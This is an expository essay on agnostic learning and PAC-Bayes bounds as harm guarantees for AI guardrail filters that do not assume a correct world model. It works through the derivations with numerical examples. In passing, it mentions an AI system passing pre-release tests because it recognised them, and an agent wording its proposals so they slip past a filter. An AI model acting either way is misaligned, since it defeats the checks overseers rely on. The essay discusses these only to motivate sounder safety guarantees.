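# PAC-Bayesian and agnostic learning bounds as safety guarantees that do not assume a true model

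## What does it mean for a guarantee not to assume a true model?

Learning theory studies how well a rule learned from past data will do on new cases. Most of its results are upper bounds on the rule's error that hold under stated assumptions. Agnostic bounds and PAC-Bayes bounds are two families of such bounds that hold even if every hypothesis available to the learner is wrong. This matters for AI safety because some of the more ambitious proposals for provably safe AI need one of the hypotheses to be exactly right.

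Many of these proposals contain a guardrail, a component that estimates the probability that a proposed action will do harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, argues for checking every action as it comes up, because tests before release are only spot checks. A system may pass them because the testers missed the conditions under which it misbehaves, or because it recognised the test. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out some of the mathematics. If several theories fit the data so far and one of them is correct, but nobody knows which, the guardrail can use the highest probability of harm that any of them gives. This estimate cannot fall below the true probability, because the correct theory is among those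 considered.

The argument no longer works if the true model is missing from the guardrail's set of world models, because the other models may all predict that an action is safe and all be wrong. The question is then whether the guardrail's estimate can be trusted when every world model in it is false.

### A filter and its vocabulary

Suppose a software agent proposes actions, such as paying an invoice or deleting a folder, and a filter reads a description of each action and passes or blocks it. The designers have a log of 10,000 past proposals, each of which a reviewer has labeled harmful or harmless. They also have 1,000 candidate filters. Each filter is a hypothesis, and the set of all 1,000 is the *hypothesis class*.

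The *loss* scores a single verdict: 1 if the filter passes a harmful action or blocks a harmless one, 0 if it gets the case right. The *risk* of a filter is its expected loss on new proposals, which here is its long-run error rate. Nobody can observe the risk. What the designers can compute is the *empirical risk*, the error rate on the log. Since harmful actions that slip through are only one of the two kinds of error, the risk is a ceiling on harm: a filter with a risk of 2% lets harm through on at most 2% of proposals, and on far fewer if most of its errors are needless blocks. (The designers could count only the harmful passes. But then a filter that blocks everything has a perfect score, so they would have to put a price on blocking somewhere else.)

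The log is informative about future proposals only if some assumption links the two. The usual one is that the data are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that every proposal, logged or new, comes from the same probability distribution and none influences another. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) builds most of the theory on this assumption. It restricts how the data arrive but not what the distribution is, so a guarantee that doesn't assume a true model can still depend on a substantial assumption. The i.i.d. assumption fails, for example, when an agent learns to word its proposals so that they get past the filter.

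In a Bayesian guardrail, each hypothesis is instead a world model that assigns a probability of harm to every action. The model becomes a filter once the designers choose a threshold for blocking. The designers start from a *prior*, which gives each model a probability before any data is observed. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's prior probability by the probability that the model assigned to the observed data, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. These rescaled probabilities are the *posterior*. For example, there might be two models of folder deletion with equal prior probabilities. Under model A, 10% of deletions do harm, and under model B, 80% do. A single harmful deletion raises the probability of B from 50% to 89%.

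*Realizability* is the assumption that the class contains the truth. For the Bayesian guardrail, this means that a model with exactly the right probabilities has a positive prior. This can hold even if the world is random, since model A is true if one deletion in ten really does harm. For the menu of filters, realizability is stricter because it means that some filter on the menu never errs. This assumption fails if two proposals have the same wording but different outcomes.

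*Misspecification* is the failure of realizability. Suppose that 30% of deletions do harm, so that A and B are both false. A's rate of 10% fits the record better than B's 80%, and this advantage compounds as deletions accumulate. After a few hundred deletions, the posterior puts almost all its weight on A instead of averaging out to about 30%. The guardrail then assigns near certainty to a harm rate that is a third of the real one.

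### Why the truth is probably not in the class

A designer can write down a class of models that contains the truth for a board game, but this is harder for an AI system at large in the world, because the world it has to model includes the computer it runs on and the people who react to its output. *Embedded World-Models*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a fully detailed model of the environment would include a fully detailed model of the agent, which would alone be as big as the agent. A similar argument came up in a conversation with the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy on the podcast AXRP (2021). An agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must be computationally simpler than the agent, which therefore does not fit into its own hypothesis space. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize the idea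 in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, where a computer-like environment of unlimited size simulates the agent as one of its finite parts. They prove that the agent's capacity is finite and that there are patterns of input and output it can never produce. Demski and Garrabrant show that self-reference adds a further problem, using the example of a map of an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and then build so as to prove it wrong. No map of that road can be accurate, however large it is. They acknowledge that the case against an exact model is not conclusive. A small agent might hold the exact laws of physics and fall short only in working out the consequences, and a construction called reflective oracles lets agents with unlimited computing power give positive probability to each other's true behaviour. An agent could also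 have a model that is nearly right, but that would not satisfy realizability, which requires the class to contain the true model.

### Two points worse than what?

Designers who do not assume realizability can still aim for the best filter in their class, even if it is flawed. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) defines agnostic learning as the requirement that, for any joint distribution of inputs and labels, the learner do almost as well as the best member of the class. This guarantee is *relative* to that best member, which is called the *comparator*. An *absolute* guarantee bounds the learner's own risk or probability of harm without reference to a comparator.

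Under the guarantee "at most 2 points worse than the best filter", if the best filter never errs, the chosen one errs on at most 2% of proposals, so at most 2% end in harm. If the best filter errs 30% of the time, the same guarantee permits an error rate of 32%, and if most of those errors are harmful proposals that pass, nearly a third of all proposals end in harm. Goldberg and colleagues mention a worse case, in which the labels are coin flips unrelated to the inputs. Every fixed rule, including the chosen filter, then errs half the time, so the guarantee holds even though the filter does no better than chance.

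Misspecification therefore raises the comparator's risk. If the menu contains a perfect filter, that risk is zero and the relative guarantee becomes absolute. *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (2026) recovers the ordinary PAC model this way, by setting the error of the best concept to zero. If the menu contains no perfect filter, the comparator's risk remains in the bound as an unknown number that more data will not shrink.

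The standard terms distinguish the sources of error. *Excess risk*, here the 2 points, is the learner's risk minus that of the best hypothesis in the class. *Approximation error* is the gap between the best hypothesis in the class and the best possible predictor. If 10 of the comparator's 30 points arise because the descriptions leave out facts that any filter would need, the other 20 are approximation error, which the designers can reduce with a richer menu of filters. To eliminate the 10, they need better descriptions.

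The designers can estimate the unknown comparator risk from the log, though. If the best filter errs on 30% of new proposals, it will very probably err on about 30% of the 10,000 in the log. Alquier distinguishes two types of bound. An *oracle bound* compares the learner's risk with the smallest risk in the class. Nobody can compute it, because it contains true risks, but it shows how close the learner comes to the best available. An *empirical bound* contains only quantities that can be calculated from the data, and it yields a *certificate*, such as a risk of at most 0.12 with 99% confidence. It doesn't show whether 0.12 reflects an unlucky sample or the best that the class allows. The certificate is more useful for deciding whether to switch the filter on, and the oracle bound for deciding whether to collect more data or write better filters.

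### Probably approximately correct

"PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". The idea comes from Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). In Valiant's setting, as Alquier explains, some rule in the class labels every case correctly, so the correct value of the risk is zero, and the learner comes close to it with high probability. In agnostic learning, the learner still only has to come close with high probability, but the target is the comparator's risk instead of zero.

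"Approximately" refers to a tolerance, here the 2 points. "Probably" refers to a confidence level, say 99%, which people often misread. It is a probability over the draw of the data. If a hundred firms each collected their own log of 10,000 proposals from the same distribution and chose a filter by the same method, on average at most one would end up with a filter outside the tolerance, because its log happened to be unrepresentative. That firm may have no way to tell this from its log.

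The 99% confidence applies to the draw of the log, not to the safety of the next action. The chance of an error on the next action is the filter's risk, which is a separate number. If the menu contains a perfect filter, the tolerance is 2% and the confidence is 99%, then the chance of an error is at most 2.98% over the random draw of both the log and the next proposal. The 1% covers the chance of a bad log, which would leave the firm, and every customer who buys a copy of its filter, with a bad filter for every later action. The 2% is an average over proposals, so a filter can satisfy it and still be wrong every time about one kind of action, provided that this kind makes up no more than 2% of proposals.

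If the designers fix one filter before they look at the log, Hoeffding's inequality bounds its risk by the empirical risk plus √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of records and 1 − δ is the confidence. With 10,000 records and 99% confidence, the added term is 1.5 percentage points, so a filter that errs on 1% of the log has a certified risk of at most 2.5%. Raising the confidence to 99.99% adds only another 0.6 points, but halving the added term at the same confidence takes four times as many records.

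### What each family of bounds delivers

If its premise holds, the Bayesian bound of Bengio and colleagues is the most useful kind for a guardrail, because it is absolute and applies to a particular action in a particular context. The premise is that the true theory has nonzero prior weight, and they list ways to avoid this assumption among their open problems. On AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy made the general point that Bayesian guarantees cover environments that match something in the prior, and that it is hard to guarantee much beyond those. A group around LawZero, Bengio's research organisation, has a more recent design. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues accept that a posterior can be mistaken under misspecification, and they state their safety result relative to the posterior, not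 the real distribution. This guarantee is also relative, but to an ideal reasoner's opinion instead of the best filter in a given set.

Agnostic bounds need no true hypothesis. In return they are relative, and they concern the average case.

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a distribution over hypotheses. In the example, the system would draw a filter at random from a weighted set for each proposal, and the bound would limit the average risk of doing so. Despite its name, the prior need not express anyone's beliefs about which filter is right. This is possible because replacing the likelihood with a loss removes the need to assume an underlying probabilistic model (Guedj, 2019). The empirical versions produce certificates, so they are absolute and do not assume realizability. However, they bound an average over filters and over proposals that resemble the log, whereas a guardrail is applied to individual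 actions. Of the three families, only the Bayesian one bounds the harm of a particular action, provided that one of its models is true.

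## What does agnostic learning promise, and compared with what?

Agnostic learning began as an attempt to avoid provisos of this kind. In *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994) counted the assumption of a perfect rule among the major limitations of Valiant's PAC model, because people who apply machine learning often make little or no such assumption. Instead, these people search a limited set of hypotheses for the best approximation and accept that even the best one may make many errors. Kearns and colleagues chose the word "agnostic", from a root meaning "not known", because the designer gives up the belief that nature has a simple explanation. Their framework is close to one that David Haussler published in 1992, which recast PAC learning as a problem in decision theory. Haussler studied how many examples a learner needs, while Kearns and colleagues mainly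 studied how much computation it needs.

### The definition

An algorithm learns a class agnostically if, given enough examples, its output has a risk at most ε above the smallest risk in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ. For every tolerance ε and confidence level 1 − δ, there must be a single sample size n that is enough whatever distribution the examples come from. The designers of a filter can therefore calculate how many records they need without knowing anything about the actions it will screen.

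The loss can take any value between zero and a fixed maximum. Designers who think a harmful pass is ten times as bad as a needless block can assign a loss of 10 to the first and 1 to the second, but the tolerance they get from a given number of records then also grows tenfold.

Kearns and colleagues distinguish the class from which the learner picks its output from the class that sets the standard, which they call the touchstone class. For example, a firm might deploy a neural network and want it to do at least as well as the best short checklist. Allowing richer outputs can make the computation easier without lowering the standard. The definition still assumes that the examples are independent of each other.

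### Why the best filter on the log is nearly the best filter

The obvious method is *empirical risk minimization*, which means picking the filter that makes the fewest errors on the log. The Hoeffding bound for a single filter doesn't justify this, because it applies to a filter the designers fixed before looking at the data. A filter picked for having the fewest errors on the log may just have been lucky. If 1,000 filters all guess at random, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets ten out of ten proposals right.

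For a finite class H, the repair is short. Take one fixed filter. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its empirical risk differs from its risk by more than t, in either direction, is at most 2e^(−2nt²). The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the *union bound*), so the probability that any filter in H is off by more than t is at most 2|H|e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives

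t = √(ln(2|H|/δ) / 2n).

With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the log is accurate to within t for every filter at once, including the winner. Learning theorists call this *uniform convergence*. Now write R for risk and R̂ for empirical risk, and let ĥ be the filter with the fewest errors on the log and h* the comparator, the filter with the lowest true risk. Then

R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + t ≤ R̂(h*) + t ≤ R(h*) + 2t.

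The outer steps use uniform convergence. The middle step holds because no filter in H, including h*, has lower empirical risk than ĥ. The excess risk is therefore at most 2√(ln(2|H|/δ) / 2n), and the proof does not assume that H contains a correct filter.

With a million filters, 100,000 records and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is 19.1, t is 0.0098 and the excess risk is at most about 0.02. In the earlier example of 1,000 filters and 10,000 records, the bound is 4.9 percentage points, and a tolerance of 2 points would require about 61,000 records. The number of filters affects the bound much less than the number of records because it appears only inside the logarithm.

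The union bound is useless for an infinite class, such as the filters that compute a danger score and block everything above a threshold, with one filter for each possible threshold. But on a log of n proposals these filters can produce at most n + 1 different patterns of verdicts, and only the patterns matter. The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* d, which measures this kind of limit, is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every combination of labels. For the threshold filters d is 1, because no threshold blocks the lower-scoring of two proposals and passes the higher-scoring one. For rules that compare a weighted sum of k features with a threshold, d is k + 1. A class of VC dimension d produces at most about (en/d)^d patterns on n records, so d times a logarithm of n replaces ln|H|, and a finer argument removes the extra logarithm. According to *The Optimal Sample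 Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026), the best possible sample size is proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², and empirical risk minimization achieves it. The paper extends this rate to classes whose members may leave some inputs unlabeled.

For large neural networks, d grows with the number of weights. If the weights far outnumber the records, the bound permits an error rate of 100% and is *vacuous*. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this dependence on the capacity of the whole class.

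### The part of the risk that the theorem controls

In the earlier example, the chosen filter's risk of 32% is the sum of 10 points of irreducible error, 20 points of approximation error and 2 points of excess risk, which textbooks also call estimation error. No predictor using the same descriptions could avoid the irreducible error. The agnostic theorem limits only the excess risk. A hundred times as many records would shrink the excess risk to 0.2 points and bring the total down to 30.2%.

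A richer class reduces the approximation error but loosens the bound on the excess risk. With 61,000 records, going from 1,000 filters to a million raises that bound from 2 points to 2.5. The larger class therefore gives a better guarantee if its best filter beats the best of the thousand by more than half a point. That seems easy to achieve with a thousand times as many filters, but the designers cannot know in advance whether it will happen. Kearns and colleagues mention a method that uses the data to make the choice, by minimizing the empirical loss plus a penalty for the complexity of the hypothesis.

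### Estimating the comparator's risk

The proof also bounds the comparator's risk. Suppose the winner among a million filters errs on 3% of 100,000 records. Every filter's error rate on the log is within 0.98 percentage points of its risk, so the winner's risk is at most 3.98%. The comparator's risk is no higher than the winner's, and it is at least 2.02% because no filter had an error rate below 3% on the log. The proof therefore gives an absolute guarantee as well as a relative one, at the same 99% confidence and with no further assumptions.

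The designers can also bound how often the filter lets a harmful action through. They still choose the filter by its total errors, then count the harmful actions it passed. Bounding both error rates at the same overall confidence widens the margin only from 0.98 to 1.00 percentage points. If the chosen filter passed harmful actions on 0.2% of the records, then at that confidence it will pass them on at most 1.2% of new proposals.

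This bound on harm holds even if every filter is wrong, but it isn't reassuring, since 1.2% of a million proposals is 12,000 harmful actions. Most of the 1.2% is statistical margin rather than observed harm. Another 100,000 fresh records, used only to test the chosen filter, would cut the margin to 0.48 percentage points, because the bound would then need to cover only that filter.

These guarantees depend on being able to observe the loss. If a reviewer marks an action as harmless and the damage appears a year later, the logged loss is too low, and the certificate is calculated from that incorrect figure. The certificate also holds only for the distribution that produced the log.

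### A guarantee without any distribution

A guarantee can also do without the assumption that cases are drawn from a distribution, but it then applies to the cases that occurred rather than to new ones. *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, a textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi, describes a repeated game. On each of T rounds, N experts (here the filters) give their advice, the system makes its decision, and the environment then reveals the correct answer, which determines everyone's loss. The environment can choose the answers in any way, even to make the system fail. The system's *regret* is its total loss minus that of the best single filter in hindsight.

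The *exponential-weights* algorithm gives each filter the weight e^(−ηL), where L is the filter's total loss so far and η is a learning rate. For pass-or-block verdicts, the system follows one filter on each round, chosen at random with probability proportional to its weight. The system's expected regret is at most ln N/η + ηT/8 for any sequence.

The proof tracks the sum of the weights, which starts at N and ends no lower than the best filter's weight, e^(−ηL*), where L* is now that filter's total loss. On each round the logarithm of the sum falls by at least η times the system's expected loss on that round, minus η²/8. The limit on how far the sum can fall therefore limits the system's total expected loss. Adding up the rounds and rearranging gives the bound. Setting η to √(8 ln N/T) minimizes the bound and makes the regret at most √(T ln N/2).

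With 10,000 rounds and 1,000 filters, η is about 0.074, so each error reduces a filter's weight by about 7%. The regret is at most 186, meaning that the system is expected to make at most 186 more errors than the best filter. Those extra errors could all be harmful actions that the system let through. If the designers don't know the number of rounds in advance, they can decrease η over time, which roughly doubles the bound to 373.

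These figures reflect how badly the algorithm can actually do. *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (Gravin, Peres and Sivan, 2016) constructs a sequence that forces a regret of √(T ln N/2) in the long run when the number of experts is even. The experts are split into two groups that succeed in turn. After the first group succeeds, the algorithm gives it slightly more weight, just before it fails. The second group's success then evens out the weights, and the cycle repeats. Near the end, a single expert succeeds on every round, and the algorithm is slow to shift its weight to that expert. Varying the learning rate, even at random, can reduce the worst-case regret by at most a third.

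Regret is relative, like excess risk. If the best filter made 3,000 errors, the system may have made 3,186. After the last round, the designers can count the best filter's errors and get an absolute figure, but only for the 10,000 completed rounds. Drawing any conclusion about the next round requires an assumption connecting it to the past. The algorithm also needs the correct verdict on every proposal, including those it blocked, even though nobody saw what those actions would have done. The comparison treats the sequence of proposals as fixed, which is a problem if the agent would have made different proposals under a different filter.

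### The statistical price

When some filter is perfect, a single error on the log rules out a candidate. A filter with risk above ε makes no errors on n records with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). By the union bound, the probability that at least one such filter makes no errors is at most |H|e^(−εn), so with confidence 1 − δ, every filter with no errors on the log has risk at most ln(|H|/δ)/n. For a million filters and 100,000 records, this bound is 0.018%, about a hundredth of the agnostic 2%.

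The error bound shrinks as 1/n if a perfect filter exists and as 1/√n in the agnostic case, so the gap in the number of records needed grows as the tolerance gets stricter. A tolerance of 0.1% takes about 18,000 records if a perfect filter exists, while the agnostic bound requires 38 million. Without a perfect filter, the learner may have to distinguish, for example, a filter that errs 30% of the time from one that errs 30.1% of the time, which is like finding which of two coins is slightly more biased.

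Prediction from expert advice has a similar gap. If one of 1,000 filters never makes a mistake, the system can follow the majority of the filters that have made none so far. Each error eliminates at least half of those filters, so the system makes at most 9 errors, compared with a regret of up to 186 in the general case. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* also gives a bound for when the best filter makes a few errors. If the designers know beforehand that it will make 100 errors in 10,000 rounds, they can tune η so that the regret is at most 44.

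Work from 2026 makes the corresponding picture for i.i.d. data much more precise. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, constructed a learner whose excess risk is at most a constant times

√(r(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n,

where r is the comparator's risk. The learner doesn't need to know r, and a matching lower bound shows that no other learner can do better by more than a constant factor. The cost of dropping realizability therefore depends on how badly realizability fails. Take d + ln(1/δ) = 20 and 100,000 records, and leave the constant aside. The expression is then about 0.8 points if the comparator errs 30% of the time, 0.16 points if it errs 1% of the time, and 0.02 points if it never errs. The constant, however, is in the hundreds of millions. Even if the comparator never errs, the bound is therefore vacuous until the log holds billions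 of records, and if the comparator errs 1% of the time, the log would need more than a million billion. The theorem settles how the risk scales, but it gives designers no number to put on a certificate.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of misspecification on the learning rate from the effect of label noise. In its setting a fixed function determines every label, so the irreducible error is zero, but the function need not belong to the class. The rate then depends on the *diameter* K of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its members disagree. If K is finite, the sample size grows only as 1/ε, and its dependence on the diameter is K^(1/3), where the earlier bound had K. For a diameter of a million, that is a factor of 100 instead of a million. The algorithm combines empirical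 risk minimization with memorization, so it can reuse the known label when an input comes up again. If K is infinite, 1/ε² remains unavoidable even without noise. Filters that threshold a weighted sum of continuous features have infinite diameter, so better descriptions of actions would not be enough to restore the fast rate for them.

*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) gives a more favourable result for finite classes, which Hanneke and Xu also presented in 2025. For any one fixed distribution, the excess risk of empirical risk minimization eventually falls exponentially in n. This happens because the best filter leads the next best by a fixed gap, and once the log is large enough to resolve that gap, picking the wrong filter becomes extremely unlikely. With 1,000 filters and a gap of one percentage point, the union bound gives no useful limit at 100,000 records, but at a million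 it limits the chance of a wrong choice to less than one in 10^18. This is consistent with the slow rate, which applies to the worst distribution at each sample size. The result is hard to turn into a guarantee because a designer who doesn't know the gap can't tell when the fast phase will begin.

### The computational price

The theorem for finite classes assumes that the learner finds the filter with the fewest errors on the log. With a million filters, the learner can try them all. For larger classes, finding the best filter may be infeasible even if each filter is a simple rule.

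Kearns and colleagues proved this for conjunctions, rules that pass an action only if it meets every condition on a list. Unless RP = NP, which few complexity theorists expect, no efficient algorithm can always find a conjunction nearly as good as the best one. They show that such an algorithm could solve the minimum set cover problem, which asks for the smallest number of given sets that together contain every object. Each object becomes a case that the rule should reject, and each set becomes a condition that rejects the objects in it but adds one small error elsewhere. The conjunction with the fewest errors then corresponds to the smallest cover. The problem stays hard even if the learner already knows the exact formula that generated the labels.

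That theorem requires the output to be a conjunction too. Lifting this kind of restriction does not help with halfspaces, the rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. When some halfspace is perfect, an efficient algorithm can find one with an arbitrarily small error. But *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) shows that if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error rate noticeably below 50%, even if some halfspace has an error rate close to zero and the algorithm may output any rule.

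The problem is easier if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. With k features, a known algorithm comes within ε of the best halfspace in time about k^(1/ε²), which is polynomial for a fixed ε but impractical for a small one. Tiegel and, independently, Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*, proved that no algorithm can be much faster under standard lattice assumptions. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, extended the result to halfspaces whose threshold is zero. They also proved it for a goal closer to a guardrail's, finding a halfspace where nearly all the cases on the positive side are good. The same limit therefore applies to a designer who cares only whether the cases let through are good.

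In the Gaussian case, efficient algorithms can achieve a weaker guarantee, that their error is at most a constant multiple of the best halfspace's. This is useful if the best halfspace errs on 0.1% of cases but worthless if it errs on 30%.

Recent work has raised some doubt about the lattice assumptions. Page (2026), in *No, Anthropic didn't break encryption. Here's why cryptographers are still worried*, reported that Anthropic's models had made a discovery that challenges the foundations of post-quantum cryptography, much of which relies on the hardness of lattice problems. Encrypted data remain safe, but if this work led to fast lattice algorithms, the halfspace results above would lose their current basis. The result for conjunctions would stand, since it doesn't involve lattices, and Tiegel notes that the general hardness of halfspaces also follows from an unrelated assumption about random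 logic formulas.

Computational hardness can weaken only the relative guarantee. If a search stops at a filter whose empirical risk is 3 points above the minimum, the bound on its excess risk grows by 3 points. If the designers do not know how far the search fell short, they cannot state this bound. But uniform convergence covers every filter in the class, including one that a poor search returned, so the designers can still add t to its error rate on the log and obtain a valid certificate, even if they do not know whether the class contained a much better filter.

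## How does a PAC-Bayes bound work, and is it relative or absolute?

Uniform convergence treats all the filters in a class alike. With 1,000 filters and a total failure probability of 1%, the union bound allots each filter 0.001%, whether it is a sensible checklist or an arbitrary one. But the proof does not need equal shares. The designers can give each filter h any share π(h) of the total, provided that the shares add up to at most 1 and that they fix them before looking at the log. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every filter at once,

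R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With 10,000 records and 99% confidence, every filter has a margin of 2.4 percentage points if the shares are equal. If they are unequal, a filter with a tenth of the total has a margin of 1.9 points, and one with a millionth has 3.0 points.

This is one of the simplest PAC-Bayes bounds. The theory dates from the late 1990s. John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson published a PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator, and McAllester proved the first bounds of this type in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1998). McAllester wanted learners to benefit from prior knowledge, as Bayesian methods do, while keeping a guarantee that holds for any distribution of i.i.d. data.

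### What the prior is for

The shares form a probability distribution over the filters. In PAC-Bayes theory, this distribution is called the prior. A Bayesian guardrail needs a prior that gives the true model some weight, but Catoni (2007) stresses in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* that a PAC-Bayes prior only has to be independent of the sample, and that the inequalities hold for any such prior.

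The prior therefore affects how wide the margins are, but not whether the certificates are valid. If the designers give most of the weight to filters that turn out to be useless, the good filters have small shares and wide margins. A good filter with a share of zero has an infinite margin, so its certificate is still valid but gives no information. None of the filters has to be correct, because the proof only compares each filter's error rate on the log with its error rate on new proposals.

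### From single filters to distributions

Shares for single filters don't work for a neural network with continuous weights, because a continuous prior gives every exact setting of the weights a probability of zero. PAC-Bayes bounds therefore apply to a distribution ρ over hypotheses, called the *posterior*. Unlike a Bayesian posterior, ρ can be any distribution, and the designers can choose it by any method after seeing the data. Write R(ρ) for the average risk of a hypothesis drawn from ρ, and R̂(ρ) for its average empirical risk. The KL divergence

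KL(ρ‖π) = Σ ρ(h) ln(ρ(h)/π(h))

replaces ln(1/π(h)), with an integral instead of the sum for a continuous class. It is zero if ρ equals π, and it grows as ρ concentrates on hypotheses that had little weight in the prior.

If 1,000 filters have equal prior weight, a posterior that puts all its weight on one of them has a divergence from the prior of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Spreading the posterior evenly over the best 100 reduces this to ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The same calculation works for filters that block every proposal whose danger score is above a threshold, even though there are infinitely many possible thresholds. If the prior is spread evenly over thresholds from 0 to 1, a posterior spread evenly over an interval of width 0.01 has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

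For a neural network, a common choice is a Gaussian prior with standard deviation σ for every weight. If the posterior has the same spread but its centre is at distance D from the prior's, the KL divergence is D²/2σ². The number of weights matters only through D, so a shift of 10σ gives a divergence of 50 nats whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion. This is how PAC-Bayes bounds avoid depending on the capacity of the whole class. But specifying the weights more precisely than the prior does can add far more to the divergence. By the formula Alquier gives, halving the standard deviation of every weight adds 0.32 nats per weight, or about 318,000 nats for a million weights. A useful bound for a large network therefore requires a posterior that still performs well when most of the weights vary randomly about as much as they do under the prior.

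### The derivation

The designers choose ρ after seeing the log, so they may favour filters that did well on it only by chance. The proof addresses this by moving from an average under ρ to an average under π, which does not depend on the log.

*Change of measure.* Let f be any function that assigns a number to each hypothesis, and let E_ρ and E_π denote averages over hypotheses drawn from ρ and π. Then for every ρ,

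E_ρ[f] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π[e^f].

This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. We can prove it by rewriting the average under π as an average under ρ, multiplying by π/ρ. This gives E_π[e^f] ≥ E_ρ[e^(f − ln(ρ/π))], where the two sides differ only if π gives weight to hypotheses that ρ doesn't. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so the right-hand side is at least e^(E_ρ[f] − KL(ρ‖π)). Taking logarithms completes the proof.

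Now let f(h) = λ(R(h) − R̂(h)), the amount by which the risk of h exceeds its estimate from the log, times a positive number λ that the designers fix in advance. If the loss is between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma shows that the average of e^(f(h)) over all possible logs is at most e^(λ²/(8n)) for any single hypothesis h. The same limit applies after averaging over hypotheses drawn from π. Since π does not depend on the log, the two averages can be taken in either order, so the average of E_π[e^f] over logs is also at most e^(λ²/(8n)).

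*Markov's inequality.* A non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the log is one for which E_π[e^f] ≤ e^(λ²/8n)/δ. Putting this into the change-of-measure inequality and dividing by λ gives

R(ρ) ≤ R̂(ρ) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λ/8n.

The condition in the Markov step involves only the prior and the log. If it holds, the bound holds for every posterior at once, including one the designers found by searching for the lowest bound. Statisticians still use this method for other problems. For instance, *Finite sample behavior of the maximum likelihood estimator in the Poisson model* (2026) uses it to prove a bound for all parameters at once by controlling an exponential moment and a divergence separately, which is easier than controlling them together.

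### Three forms of the bound

The best value of λ is √(8n(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))). It depends on the posterior and hence on the data, whereas the proof needs a λ fixed in advance. The designers can prepare a list of values and cover them all with a union bound, or they can use a form without λ. The first such form for general classes was McAllester's square-root bound:

R(ρ) ≤ R̂(ρ) + √((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln n + 8) / (2n − 1)).

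Matthias Seeger and John Langford proved the first version of a bound that is much tighter when errors are rare. It uses the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities q and p,

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The version in Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, is

kl(R̂(ρ)‖R(ρ)) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

The certificate is the largest value of R(ρ) that satisfies this inequality. The proof follows the same steps with f(h) = n·kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)). Maurer showed that the average of e^f over logs is at most 2√n for samples of eight or more. For losses of 0 or 1, the average is also at least √n, so this proof method cannot remove the logarithm of n from the bound. An earlier version of the bound had 2n in place of 2√n. With 10,000 records, this change lowers the failure probability for the same bound from 1 in 100 to less than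 1 in 10,000.

By Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) is at least 2(p − q)², so the binary-KL form implies a square-root form with margin √((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)). This form has better constants than McAllester's.

Catoni's form keeps λ and has no logarithm of n:

R(ρ) ≤ [1 − exp(−(λR̂(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n)] / (1 − e^(−λ/n)).

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) uses a variant that holds for all values of λ at once, so the designers can choose λ after seeing the data. This variant replaces ln(1/δ) with ln((2 + √(2n))/δ). Minimizing the bound over λ is equivalent to solving the binary-KL form.

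### Zero harms in 10,000 cases

Suppose the loss counts only harmful actions that a filter passes, and no filter in the posterior passed a harmful action in a log of 10,000 proposals. Let the KL divergence be 50 nats and δ be 0.05. Then ln(2√n/δ) is 8.3, and the right-hand side of the binary-KL form is 58.3/10,000, or 0.00583. With no observed harm, the left-hand side is −ln(1 − R(ρ)), so the bound certifies a harm rate of at most 0.58%. The square-root form gives a limit of 5.4% with the improved constants and 6.5% with McAllester's original constants.

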